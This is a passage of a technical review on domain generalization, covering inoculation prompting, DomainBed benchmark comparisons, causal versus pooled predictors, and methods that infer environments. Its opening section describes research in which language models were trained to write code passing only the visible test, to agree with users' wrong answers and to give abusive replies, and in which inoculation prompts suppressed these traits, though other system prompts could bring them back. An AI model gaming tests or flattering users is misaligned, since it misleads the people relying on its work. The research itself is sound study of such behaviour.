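Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tests a case much closer to the scanner mark. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. The test data reversed this relation, as hospital C does with the mark. The training examples came with an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance. The best wording of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy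 lost to the misleading relation, averaged over at least ten runs. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food, did much worse.

This approach needs only one training environment, whereas invariant risk minimization needs several. But to write the instruction, a developer must already know which feature is unstable (here, the scanner mark), just as worst-group training requires the right groups.

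In the other three tests, Wichers and colleagues inoculated models against writing code that passes only the visible test, agreeing with a user's wrong answers, and giving abusive replies. Most of the training instructions that asked for the unwanted behaviour reduced it. For code, models trained with two of the four instructions produced correct solutions more often than the original model, although every solution in the training data passed only the visible test.

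### Why inoculation works, and where it fails

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For a choice between two responses, the log loss pushes up the log-odds of the trained response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If an instruction raises the initial probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05, while the push towards capitals stays strong.

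To test this, they first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated the model against speaking Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 in two settings, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. But in the coding test with Qwen 2, inoculation helped even though no instruction brought out any cheating before fine-tuning. They suggest that the original model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Inoculation may therefore do more than make the behaviour less surprising, or sampled answers may be too crude to measure that surprise.

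The reported failures are of several kinds.

- Small changes of wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".
- The trait remains available. Tan and colleagues could bring back harmful behaviour with other system prompts, including one that only mentioned the security of the model's code.
- Inoculating against one trait can affect another. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, although this did not happen with a smaller model.
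- Some instructions don't elicit the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), this often happened with harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refused the request, and the best of ten rewordings elicited more of it.

### What the model does when the label is missing

A model with a fixed group indicator isn't trained to handle a missing label, so its prediction in that case depends on how the modeller coded the groups. A hospital modeller could borrow from MeCo and replace the group with "unknown" in some training records. The model would then learn the pooled prediction for "unknown", which is better than an arbitrary number but still inaccurate when the mix of groups differs from the training data.

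Inoculation prompting works without any such training because the model had already learned to respond without the instruction before fine-tuning began. The language model that saw addresses throughout its training had never learned to work without them, which may be why it lost more than five points when they were removed. A risk model fitted from scratch to hospital records also lacks this earlier training. Unlike the methods that adapt to a batch, these models do not adjust their rules to a new hospital's patients as a group.

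## Whether using the labels beats ignoring them

Pooled training needs no environment labels, no extra penalty to tune and no batch of images from the new hospital. A method that uses the labels is worth the extra effort only if it predicts better in new environments. In most published comparisons the difference has been small or absent.

### The case for pooling

Suppose that new environments come from the same population as the training ones and that the model receives only x. For any rule f, the error rate averaged over new environments is

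Σₑ P(e) · P(f(x) ≠ y | e) = P(f(x) ≠ y),

and the environment no longer appears on the right-hand side. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the best rule is then the one that picks the most probable outcome under P(y | x) in the combined population, which is what pooled training estimates. IRM, group DRO and feature matching use the labels in training but still predict from x alone, so none of them can beat this rule on average.

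The argument also applies to unstable features. In the pneumonia example, following the scanner mark beats following the opacity on average whenever the mark agrees with the outcome in more than 75% of patients across all hospitals, however much its reliability varies between hospitals.

This argument does not always hold. It applies to an ideal predictor, and labels may help a learner get closer to that ideal when data is limited, as they did in the EmBER simulations. It is about average performance, but a regulator may care more about the worst hospital. It also assumes that the training hospitals represent future ones, which A and B do not if hospitals like C exist. Finally, it assumes that the model receives only x, but a model may also receive metadata or a batch of inputs. Only experiments can show how much these exceptions matter in practice.

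### DomainBed

The best-known experiments are in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021). Earlier papers had used different networks and datasets, and some did not explain how the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a software framework that runs every method under the same conditions. The 2021 version of their paper compares fourteen methods, including pooled training, on seven image datasets. Two are synthetic (Colored MNIST and rotated digits). In the other five, the environments are things like artistic styles or the locations of wildlife cameras.

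For each dataset, they held out each environment in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment. They used 80% of the examples in each environment for training and the rest for choosing settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 58,000 models. For the five natural datasets, every method started from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

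Pooled training reached an average accuracy of 66.6%. The best method, CORAL, reached 67.5%, and the worst, another feature-matching method called MMD, reached 63.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat pooling by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of pooling by 3.7 points on the five natural datasets. Some earlier reports of progress came from comparing methods on different networks, so the gains may have come from the networks.

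The results are less negative about labels than the summary suggests. Three repetitions give little power to detect a gain of one point, and CORAL was at least as accurate as pooling on all seven datasets. V-REx was one point worse than pooling on average, but only because of DomainNet, the dataset with the lowest accuracies, where its results also varied widely between repetitions. On the other six datasets together, it was very slightly ahead. But a tie with pooling is weak evidence that a method works, because many of the methods add a penalty whose strength can be set to zero, which makes them the same as pooled training.

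Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that practitioners use pooling or CORAL. They also cautioned that such a negative claim holds only for the setting in which it was tested. DomainBed remains a standard framework, but its published results have not kept up with new methods. The copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *DomainBed* page still lists the October 2020 results as current.

### How the choice of validation data decides the ranking

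Researchers have to choose every method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty, using data with known outcomes. No such data exist for a new environment, so they have to use a substitute, and their choice of substitute can determine which method performs best.

Suppose a learner trains two models for the pneumonia task, one that follows the scanner mark and one that uses only the opacity. On held-out patients from hospitals A and B, the mark model scores 85% and the opacity model 75%, so the developer keeps the mark model. Holding out one training hospital at a time does not change the choice, because the mark model scores 80% when trained on A and tested on B, and 90% when trained on B and tested on A. The developer would choose the opacity model only after testing on patients with known outcomes from a hospital like C. A method can therefore find the invariant predictor, and the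 developer can still discard it when choosing the settings.

DomainBed shows the same effect, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings in three ways.

| Data for choosing settings | Colored MNIST, pooled | Colored MNIST, IRM | All datasets, pooled | All datasets, IRM | All datasets, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
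| Each training environment in turn | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Examples from the test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats pooling by half a point with the usual validation data and by ten points with validation data from the test environment. The claim that no method beats pooling by more than one point is also false in the middle row, where CORAL is 1.8 points ahead.

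The pooled network's average accuracy on Colored MNIST, 51.5%, is close to what simple arithmetic gives. Colour matches the label in 90% of images in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third. When the 10% environment is hidden, the network predicts from colour and is right for 10% of the images. When either of the others is hidden, the training data combine the 10% environment with one where colour usually matches the label. Colour is then nearly useless in the pooled data, so the network relies on the digit's shape, which is right for 75% of images. The average over the three cases is (10 + 75 + 75)/3, or 53.3%.

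The 36.7% in the middle row can be explained by how the settings were chosen. With two training environments, hiding one to test on leaves only one to train on. If the two training environments include the 10% environment, a network that learns the colour rule in one scores only 10% or 20% in the other, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. The procedure therefore favours settings that prevent learning. The expected average would be (10 + 50 + 50)/3, or 36.7%. This way of choosing settings can therefore be the worst one when there are very few training environments, even though it sounds like the best way to prepare for a new environment.

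Using the test environment to choose settings is not a legitimate way to compare methods, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, because outcomes from a new hospital are not yet available. Still, doing so raised pooling's average by 2.1 points, more than any change of method did under the usual validation. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since any such rule depends on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones.

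Validation on the training environments assumes that the new environment is similar to them. A classic theory supports this by bounding the error in a new environment by the training error plus a measure of the distance between the training and new distributions. But *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022) reports that this theory does not closely explain how well pooled models did in new environments on three popular datasets, so the reasons for pooling's success on these benchmarks are not fully understood.

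### A stronger pooled baseline

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) asked how far pooled training could improve if researchers tuned it as carefully as they tune new methods. They trained each model until its accuracy on held-out training data stopped rising, then retrained it on all the data, including the held-out part. They started from better pretrained weights and averaged the network's weights during training. They also trained the new final layer alone first, so that its large early errors would not damage the pretrained features.

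On the five natural datasets in DomainBed, this raised the accuracy of pooled training from 64.2% to 68.9% with the same type of network. Removing weight averaging lowered accuracy the most, by 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the better starting weights and 1.2 for retraining on all the data. With a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, though much of that gain depended on the choice of pretrained weights.

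The labels seem to help less when the baseline is stronger. On these five datasets, CORAL beat pooling by 1.3 points in DomainBed's original results, but by 0.3 points in the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, which lists a stronger result for ordinary pooling. Adding CORAL to pooling with weight averaging gained 0.4 points. Teterwak and colleagues also tried using the labels more directly, by training a specialist model for each environment and averaging the specialists' weights. This did about two points worse than averaging the weights of one general model, possibly because each environment had too little data.

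The main ERM++ comparison does not add CORAL, or any other penalty based on environment labels, to the complete ERM++ recipe. The results show that good training has helped more than the labels so far, but not whether the labels would improve a model that is already trained well. ERM++ also makes some use of the labels, to include an equal number of examples from every environment in each training batch.

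The network's pretraining data may also already include the "new" environment. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a web collection typical of the data used to pretrain such networks, for copies of the benchmark images. They found near-exact copies of 7.5% to 9% of the sampled images from three of the five datasets. CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, classified PACS with 96.1% accuracy without any training on PACS. On two WILDS tasks whose images are less like those on the web, satellite photographs and tissue slides, its accuracy was only 19.7% and 55.3%. Training on sketches and testing on photographs may therefore measure how much a network retained from pretraining on photographs rather than how well it handles a new environment.

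### The comparisons on WILDS

WILDS, the benchmark that Koh and colleagues built from real applications, has a public leaderboard where researchers submit results for new methods. Zhu and colleagues quote the following results for product reviews, where each reviewer is an environment and the test reviewers are new. All the methods used the same language model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile |
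|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| CORAL | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| LISA, the leading method on this task | 70.7% | 54.7% |

Pooling had the highest average. On the tenth percentile, the leaderboard's official measure, LISA was half a point ahead, which is less than the variation between runs. Group DRO did slightly worse than pooling on this measure of performance in the worst environments, even though it is designed to protect them.

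These results are harder to dismiss than those on photographs and sketches, because reviewers use the stars differently. No single rule is best for everyone, so the labels contain useful information. But a method that uses only the text must predict the same rating for two reviewers who write the same words, even if they would give different stars. The sentiment ratings show the same limit, with pooling and group DRO both reaching 49.1% and CORAL reaching 48.4%.

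On Camelyon17, in-context training did just as well when its training sequences mixed the hospitals, so a large gain on WILDS does not always show that labels help.

### Causal features in tables of data

A network trained on images or text builds its own features, and it is hard to check whether it has kept the stable ones. Tabular data allows a more direct test because each column has a name, such as age or occupation, so a researcher can decide which columns plausibly cause the outcome. The researcher can then train one model on those columns and another on all of them, and compare the two models in a new environment.

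Zuo and Wang cite two papers as evidence that predictors restricted to causal features, or trained to be invariant, often fail to outperform pooled training on all features, and can do worse even when the test environments differ substantially from the training ones. The first is *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The second, by Gardner and colleagues (2023), studies shifts in tabular data with a benchmark called TableShift.

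Such a result can occur even when the model that uses everything loses more accuracy. In the pneumonia example, the accuracy of a rule that follows the scanner mark drops from 90% in hospital A to 80% in hospital B, while a rule that follows the opacity stays at 75%. The mark is less stable but more accurate in both hospitals. Someone who measures only the drop will prefer the opacity, even though patients in B benefit from the mark's higher accuracy.

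Searching for invariance can give much worse predictions than ignoring the environment labels. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, treating each day as an environment. Invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of the four features in every test, so it predicted the same average for every hour. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four features, which ignored the labels.

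### Benchmarks that never break the relation

Defenders of invariance reply to all these results by pointing to the benchmarks. According to Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favour pooling because their shifts leave intact the unstable relations that pooling exploits. If such a relation still holds in the test environment, removing it can only reduce accuracy, so pooling does better even if the relation would fail in other environments.

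In the pneumonia example, suppose the mark agrees with the outcome in a fraction r of patients at the test hospital. The pooled rule scores r there and a rule using the opacity scores 75%, so removing the mark helps only if r is below 75%. If r is 80%, the mark is unstable, because its agreement has shifted from a training average of 85%. Yet a benchmark using this test hospital would rank the pooled rule above every method that removes the mark, however well that method works.

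Before using a benchmark, researchers can check it by training a reference model without the suspected feature, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with grey digits. If the reference model does no better than the pooled model in the test environment, the benchmark cannot show a benefit from removing that feature.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had made a similar observation in the first version of the DomainBed paper. They wrote that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but "likely bears no information about the true image-to-label mapping". A universal Bayes classifier, one rule that is best in every environment, probably exists for those datasets. Colored MNIST is also the dataset on which IRM and V-REx gained most over pooling when the validation data came from the test environment. This pattern fits the reply well, but a single synthetic dataset cannot prove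 it.

The reply rebuts the claim that benchmarks have refuted invariance, but it does not show that pooling is a bad choice. Benchmarks may rarely break unstable relations because new environments rarely do. If fewer than about 13% of new hospitals resemble C and the rest resemble D, pooling is better on average, and a representative benchmark should rank it first. To settle the question, we would need to know how often relations break where people actually deploy models, which we cannot learn from a collection of datasets chosen for convenience.

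### Unstable features as stand-ins for missing causes

Zuo and Wang explain why causal features can perform worse even when the test is sound. The theory behind invariance assumes that the model has all the direct causes of the outcome, but real records usually lack some of them. A feature that is not a cause can then be a proxy for a missing one, as a laboratory value can be for unrecorded illness severity.

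Their model has two causes, C1 and C2, of which only C2 appears in the data. A third variable, X, depends on both causes but does not affect the outcome:

- Y = C1 + C2 + noise
- X = C1 − C2 + noise

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. On its own, X is uncorrelated with Y, because the contributions of C1 and C2 cancel. But adding C2 to X gives C1 plus noise, which is an imperfect reading of the missing cause. Half of that reading is the best estimate of C1, so the best linear prediction is

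C2 + ½(X + C2) = 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X.

A model that uses only C2 predicts that Y equals C2. Its error is C1 plus the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. With both features, the error contains half of C1, half of the noise in X, and all of the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. Adding X reduces the mean squared error by a quarter, even though X causes nothing.

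Now suppose that someone fits both models in this original environment and applies them elsewhere without refitting.

| New environment | Error with C2 only | Error with C2 and X | Variance of X minus variance of C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C2 gains noise with variance 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| X gains noise with variance 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6 |

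The second row contradicts the usual view that causal predictors are the safe choice. The mechanism that produces Y has not changed, but the missing cause has. The model with only C2 cannot account for this change, while the model with X accounts for half of it. The relation between Y and C2 is not invariant in this environment either, because patients with the same C2 now have outcomes 2 higher on average. A method that searches for invariant features would find none.

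In the last row, something has disturbed X itself, and dropping X is better. If v is the total variance of the noise in X, the larger model's error is 1.25 + v/4, which exceeds the causal model's error of 2 when v is above 3. The noise variance therefore has to more than triple before the causal model is more accurate. This agrees with the general result, cited by Zuo and Wang, that causal predictors are best in the worst case if shifts can be arbitrarily large, but other predictors can be more accurate if shifts are limited in size.

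### Learning when to keep the stand-in

The last column of the table suggests a compromise. The difference between the two variances rises only when X becomes noisier, and anyone can calculate it from unlabelled data. In this example, a model should drop X when the difference exceeds 4, unless the mean of C1 has also shifted, which makes X more valuable and raises the threshold. Zuo and Wang's method learns such a rule from the training environments, without anyone deriving it by hand:

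1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the features, using the pooled data from all training environments.
2. Measure the error of every predictor in each training environment separately.
3. Summarize the inputs of each environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
4. Learn a rule that maps the summary to the subset with the lowest expected error.
5. In a new environment, calculate the summary from unlabelled inputs and use the subset that the rule selects.

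The method needs environment labels for steps 2 to 4 but estimates all the coefficients from the pooled data, so it is only a limited correction to pooling. In simulations of the model above, Zuo and Wang varied the training data and averaged the error over 60 new environments, some with a shift in C1 and others with noise in C2 or X.

| Training data | Learned rule | C2 only | C2 and X always |
|---|---|---|---|
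| 20 environments for each kind of shift | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| 5 environments for each kind of shift | 2.15 | 3.38 | 2.30 |
| 5 environments for each kind of shift, very noisy outcomes | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |
| 20 environments for each kind, but no shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |

The learned rule has the lowest error in the first two rows, but the predictor that always includes X, which is ordinary pooled regression, gets most of the benefit. With few environments and noisy outcomes, the learned rule is worse than pooling because it fits chance differences between environments. If no training environment disturbs X, the rule cannot learn when to drop it and does exactly as well as pooling.

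The results on real data are also modest. For the bicycle rentals, the mean squared error was 33.8, about 4% below that of ordinary regression. The more flexible linear model described earlier had a lower error, 30.4, because four features and hundreds of training days were enough for it to adjust every coefficient to the day.

The income test used 1.66 million census records, with each American state and Puerto Rico as an environment. The new method had an error of 0.6140, 0.4% lower than ordinary regression's 0.6165. The average error varied by about 0.02 between the five blocks of held-out states, roughly eight times the gain. Because all methods were tested on the same states, the gain may be more certain than this variation suggests, but a difference this small would hardly matter to a user. Zuo and Wang also had to use a version of the method that weights each feature instead of choosing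 a subset, and their theoretical guarantee does not cover that version.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with the strongest available form of pooling and add the labels to it. The two models should have the same pretrained weights, training length and number of tuning attempts, as in DomainBed. A useful control is to shuffle the environment labels and train again. If a method gains as much with shuffled labels, the gain comes from its architecture or extra regularization rather than from knowing which environment each example came from.

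The researchers would have to fix the rule for choosing settings before they see any outcomes from the test environments. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), even under DomainBed's protocol, information about the test data can leak through the range of settings researchers choose to search. The paper recommends testing each trained model in several new environments instead of one. To reduce leakage from pretraining, it also recommends using weights pretrained with self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels. It would also be sensible to search the pretraining data for copies of the test images, as Teterwak and colleagues did.

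The test environments should include some in which the suspected relation breaks and some in which it holds, with a reference model to confirm which is which. Results for the two kinds should be reported separately, because a single average depends on their proportions. Developers could then weight the results by their own estimate of how often the relation breaks. Most published error margins describe variation across repeated training runs, but for a model that will serve many hospitals, variation in accuracy across hospitals matters more.

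The task should also be one that somebody needs to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that a person who wants to classify cartoons would just collect a few labelled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as better subjects. For such tasks, a natural alternative to every method here is to label a small sample from the new environment. A fair test would report how many labelled cases would match the gain from the environment labels.

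## How many environments are needed, and what if labels are missing or wrong

In the example of the opacity (X1) and the scanner mark (X2), the environment labels were useful because the mark agreed with the outcome in 90% of patients in hospital A and 80% in hospital B. If it had agreed in 85% of patients in both hospitals, the mark would have looked as stable as the opacity, and a predictor that uses both features would have had a penalty of zero in IRM and V-REx. Adding a hundred more hospitals at 85% would not change this, but adding one like hospital C, where the mark agrees in 10% of patients, would show that the mark is unstable.

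The number of environments therefore matters less than whether they differ in the ways that new ones will. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived a threshold of more environments than unstable features, but even meeting it helps only if the extra environments are not copies of the earlier ones.

### Environments as a random sample

If the training hospitals are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model, a counting argument gives the number needed. Set a target, such as an error of at most 25%, and consider a rule that misses it in more than a fraction ε of all hospitals. The chance that this rule meets the target in all E training hospitals is at most (1 − ε)^E. With K candidate rules, the chance that any such rule slips through is at most

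K · (1 − ε)^E.

Two yes-or-no features allow 16 different rules. With ε at 5% and a 5% risk of being misled, the learner needs 113 hospitals, compared with 59 for checking a single rule chosen in advance. Both figures assume each hospital has enough patients to measure the error exactly. The learner also needs the environment labels, because it has to check each hospital separately.

A neural network can express infinitely many rules, so K is not useful for neural networks. The number of environments needed depends instead on how freely the rules can succeed in some environments while failing in others. The rules *shatter* a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some rule meets the target throughout one part and misses it throughout the other. The domain shattering dimension of Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) is the size of the largest set that the rules can shatter.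 It is the counterpart of the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's flexibility that counts examples instead of environments.

The 16 rules shatter the pair A and C. Using the opacity meets the 25% target in both hospitals, following the mark meets it only in A, reversing the mark meets it only in C, and diagnosing everyone with pneumonia meets it in neither. The rules cannot shatter three hospitals that differ only in the mark's reliability. Each rule's error is linear in that reliability, so no rule can meet the target in the outer two hospitals and miss it in the middle one. The dimension is therefore 2. A and B are too similar to be shattered, since every rule that meets the target in one meets it in the other.

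By standard VC theory, the number of environments needed grows at most in proportion to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. But a flexible network that can recognize each hospital from its images can produce any combination of successes and failures across hospitals, so it can shatter any number of them. The dimension is then infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee.

Most benchmarks have only a few environments. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) write that Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) blame this shortage for the poor results of domain generalization. Zheng and Teng object that the shortage can explain why methods do badly, but not why pooled training sometimes does well with equally few environments.

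### More hospitals or more patients

For a fixed number of patients, it is usually better to spread them over more hospitals. Suppose the mark's reliability averages 85% over all hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them. If a learner estimates this average from E hospitals with N patients each, the squared standard error is about

0.01/E + 0.12/(E·N).

With 1,000 patients from each of five hospitals, the standard error is 4.5 points, and adding more patients from the same five would barely reduce it. Sampling the same total of 5,000 patients from fifty hospitals, 100 from each, reduces it to 1.5 points.

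Two preprints from September 2026 ask how small the sample from each environment can be. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, assumes a yes-or-no outcome, a bounded loss, a set of rules with finite VC dimension, and a margin condition that limits how many cases are close to 50:50. The required sample per environment then has the form

N ≥ a/E + b,

where a and b grow as the target error shrinks, and b also grows with the VC dimension. More environments reduce the number of patients needed from each, but never below b. For new environments, the error bound has a further term for the distance between the training and new distributions, which no amount of training data reduces.

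Separate rules for each environment fit the training data at least as well as one shared rule, but the proof assumes the reverse. If two hospitals have the same inputs but opposite correct labels, any shared rule is wrong half the time, yet the bound falls to zero as the samples grow. The formula could therefore hold only where one rule is nearly the best in every environment, which excludes strong posterior drift.

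In the other preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), Zheng studies pooled training with a penalty on complicated rules. The main result assumes a convex, bounded loss and rules from a kernel space, a family of functions with a built-in measure of complexity. Under these assumptions, a stronger penalty keeps the training error closer to the error in new environments, again apart from the distance term. But a strong enough penalty also makes the model predict the same for everyone, so the rule is useless even though its training error is an accurate guide to its error in new environments.

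The stated rate is also far too optimistic. For ten hospitals with one patient each and a fixed rule that is right half the time, the formula gives a chance of six or more errors of no more than about two in a billion. The actual chance is 38%. Neither preprint gives a sample size that a developer could rely on.

### When the training environments differ strongly

Zheng and Teng propose that pooled training approaches the invariant predictor when the training environments differ enough. In their main example, a feature z1 causes the outcome, y = γ·z1 + noise, and a second feature is a noisy copy of the outcome, z2 = y + noise. If the two noise terms have variances b and c, pooled regression gives

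- a weight of γ·c/(b + c) to z1,
- a weight of b/(b + c) to z2.

With several environments of equal size, the pooled c is the average of the environments' values. In the first dataset, b is 1 and c is 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, so the weight on z2 is 0.33. In the second, c runs from 1 to 30 across thirty environments, averaging 15.5, and the weight falls to 0.06. Thirty identical environments with c at 15.5 would give the same weight. Pooling gives z2 a small weight because z2 is noisy, whether or not the noise differs between environments.

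Their experiment on Colored MNIST has the same problem. They widened the gap between the two training environments and tested on the usual third environment, where colour matches the label in 10% of images.

| Colour matches the label in training | Pooled | IRM | V-REx | Pooled, grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% | 28.0% | 64.5% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% | 49.4% | 64.5% |

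Widening the gap also lowered colour's average reliability from 85% to 70%, below the 75% of digit shape. At that average, an ideal pooled learner would switch to shape even with no gap, when colour matched the label in 70% of images in both environments. A cleaner test would widen the gap but keep the average at 85%, for example with 100% and 70%. The ideal pooled learner would then still follow colour. With the wider gap and the 70% average, IRM was eight points better than pooling, so the environment labels were still useful.

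The general theorem does not repair the argument. It bounds how often a learned rule is far from the correct one, and the bound improves as a quantity α grows. But α is only an upper limit on the differences between environments, so identical environments satisfy the condition even when α is large. The theorem also covers every learned rule, however bad, and it cannot be true for all of them.

Pooled training can lead a model to rely on the stable feature without environment labels if the unstable relation fails to hold in one training environment, as in DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST.

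### Two processes with the same pooled data

Archives often lose the environment labels or never had them. It is tempting to look for the environments in the pooled data, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example has the same percentages as the pneumonia case. Of every 10,000 patients in the pooled data, both features are right in 6,375, only the opacity in 1,125, only the mark in 2,125 and neither in 375. Two different processes produce exactly these numbers:

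- The opacity is right in 75% of patients everywhere, and the mark in 90% in one hospital and 80% in the other.
- The mark is right in 85% of patients everywhere, and the opacity in 80% in one hospital and 70% in the other.

A learner should keep the opacity in the first case and the mark in the second. IRM can tell the cases apart with the hospital labels, but without them both cases give the learner the same data, so any method that keeps one feature is wrong in one case. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any pooled distribution of this kind could also have come from another process with different invariant features.

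Their own remedy is to use *auxiliary information* Z, such as the date or place of each recording. The learner divides the training examples into a chosen number of environments according to Z, then minimizes

pooled loss + λ · Σₖ (loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a classifier fitted to environment k alone).

The second term is large when the features call for different classifiers in different environments. The learner searches for the division of the data that makes this term as large as possible, and for features that keep it small under that division. If the mark was right in 90% of patients before a certain date and 80% after it, dividing by date would replace the lost hospital labels. In the second process, the same search would find that the opacity had changed. If neither feature's reliability varies with Z, the method learns nothing from Z. Lin and colleagues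 report results comparable to those of IRM with the true environments.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Other methods use only the inputs and outcomes, so they must have a built-in preference about which feature to distrust. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data.
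2. Keep this model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

Creager and colleagues show that when the reference model relies only on an unstable feature, the division that most violates invariance puts the examples where that feature matches the outcome in one environment and the rest in the other. In the pneumonia example, the mark predicts the outcome correctly for every patient in the first inferred environment and for none in the second, while the opacity does so for 75% in both. The mark's accuracy differs much more between these environments than between the recorded ones, where it is 90% and 80%, so inferred environments can in principle be better than recorded ones.

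The same procedure would mark the opacity as unstable if the reference model relied on it. Sorting patients by whether a feature predicted their label correctly makes any imperfect feature look unstable. EIIL therefore works when the feature the pooled model relies on most is the unstable one. Lin and colleagues tested this with a second version of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and shape is not, but the pooled data have the same distribution of shape, colour and label as in the original.

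| Test accuracy | Environment labels | Original (shape is stable) | Reversed roles (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Pooled training on the stable feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL matched IRM on the original task without environment labels, but on the other version it discarded the feature it should have kept. The pooled model relies on colour in both versions, so it does poorly on the original and well on the other.

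EIIL also depends on when the reference model stops training. If that model trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and no longer makes the mistakes that reveal the unstable feature. Developers have usually chosen the stopping point using group labels on validation data, even though EIIL was meant to replace such labels. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) lists EIIL's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the hair-colour task, as 77.8% with validation group labels and 41.7% without them. Pooled training without group labels reached 63.3%.

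XRM, their own method, avoids this problem by judging each example with a network that has not trained on it.

1. Split the training data at random and train one of two twin networks on each half.
2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the twin that did not train on it. If they differ, replace the label with that prediction, with a probability that depends on the twin's confidence. With two outcomes, a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label with probability 80%.
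3. Choose the settings that lead to the most changed labels.
4. Put every example that either twin gets wrong in one environment and all others in a second.

The changed labels make both twins rely even more on the feature they already rely on most. A method such as group DRO then combines the two environments with the outcome and uses each combination as a group. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 88.7% when using the recorded groups.

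Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that XRM is biased against whatever a network learns fastest, which in Colored MNIST is colour. They tested four versions of the dataset, varying which feature is stable and which is more reliable in the pooled data.

| Stable feature | More reliable feature in the pooled data | Pooled training | XRM with group DRO | Best use of the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
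| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM helps in the two versions where shape is stable and does harm in the two where colour is stable. The first and last versions have indistinguishable pooled data, as do the middle two, so a developer could not tell from the training data whether XRM would help or do harm. The pooled results are harder to explain. In the middle two versions, the 67% result requires a network that mostly uses shape, while the 75% result requires one that uses colour, even though the pooled data are the same. The procedure for choosing settings may have favoured different networks in the two versions.

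Pezeshki and colleagues also tested XRM on new environments, using five natural image datasets from DomainBed. CORAL's accuracy averaged 64.2% with the recorded environments and 62.8% with the discovered ones, while pooled training averaged 61.1%. Most of the difference between recorded and discovered environments came from one dataset, DomainNet, where accuracy was six points higher with the recorded labels.

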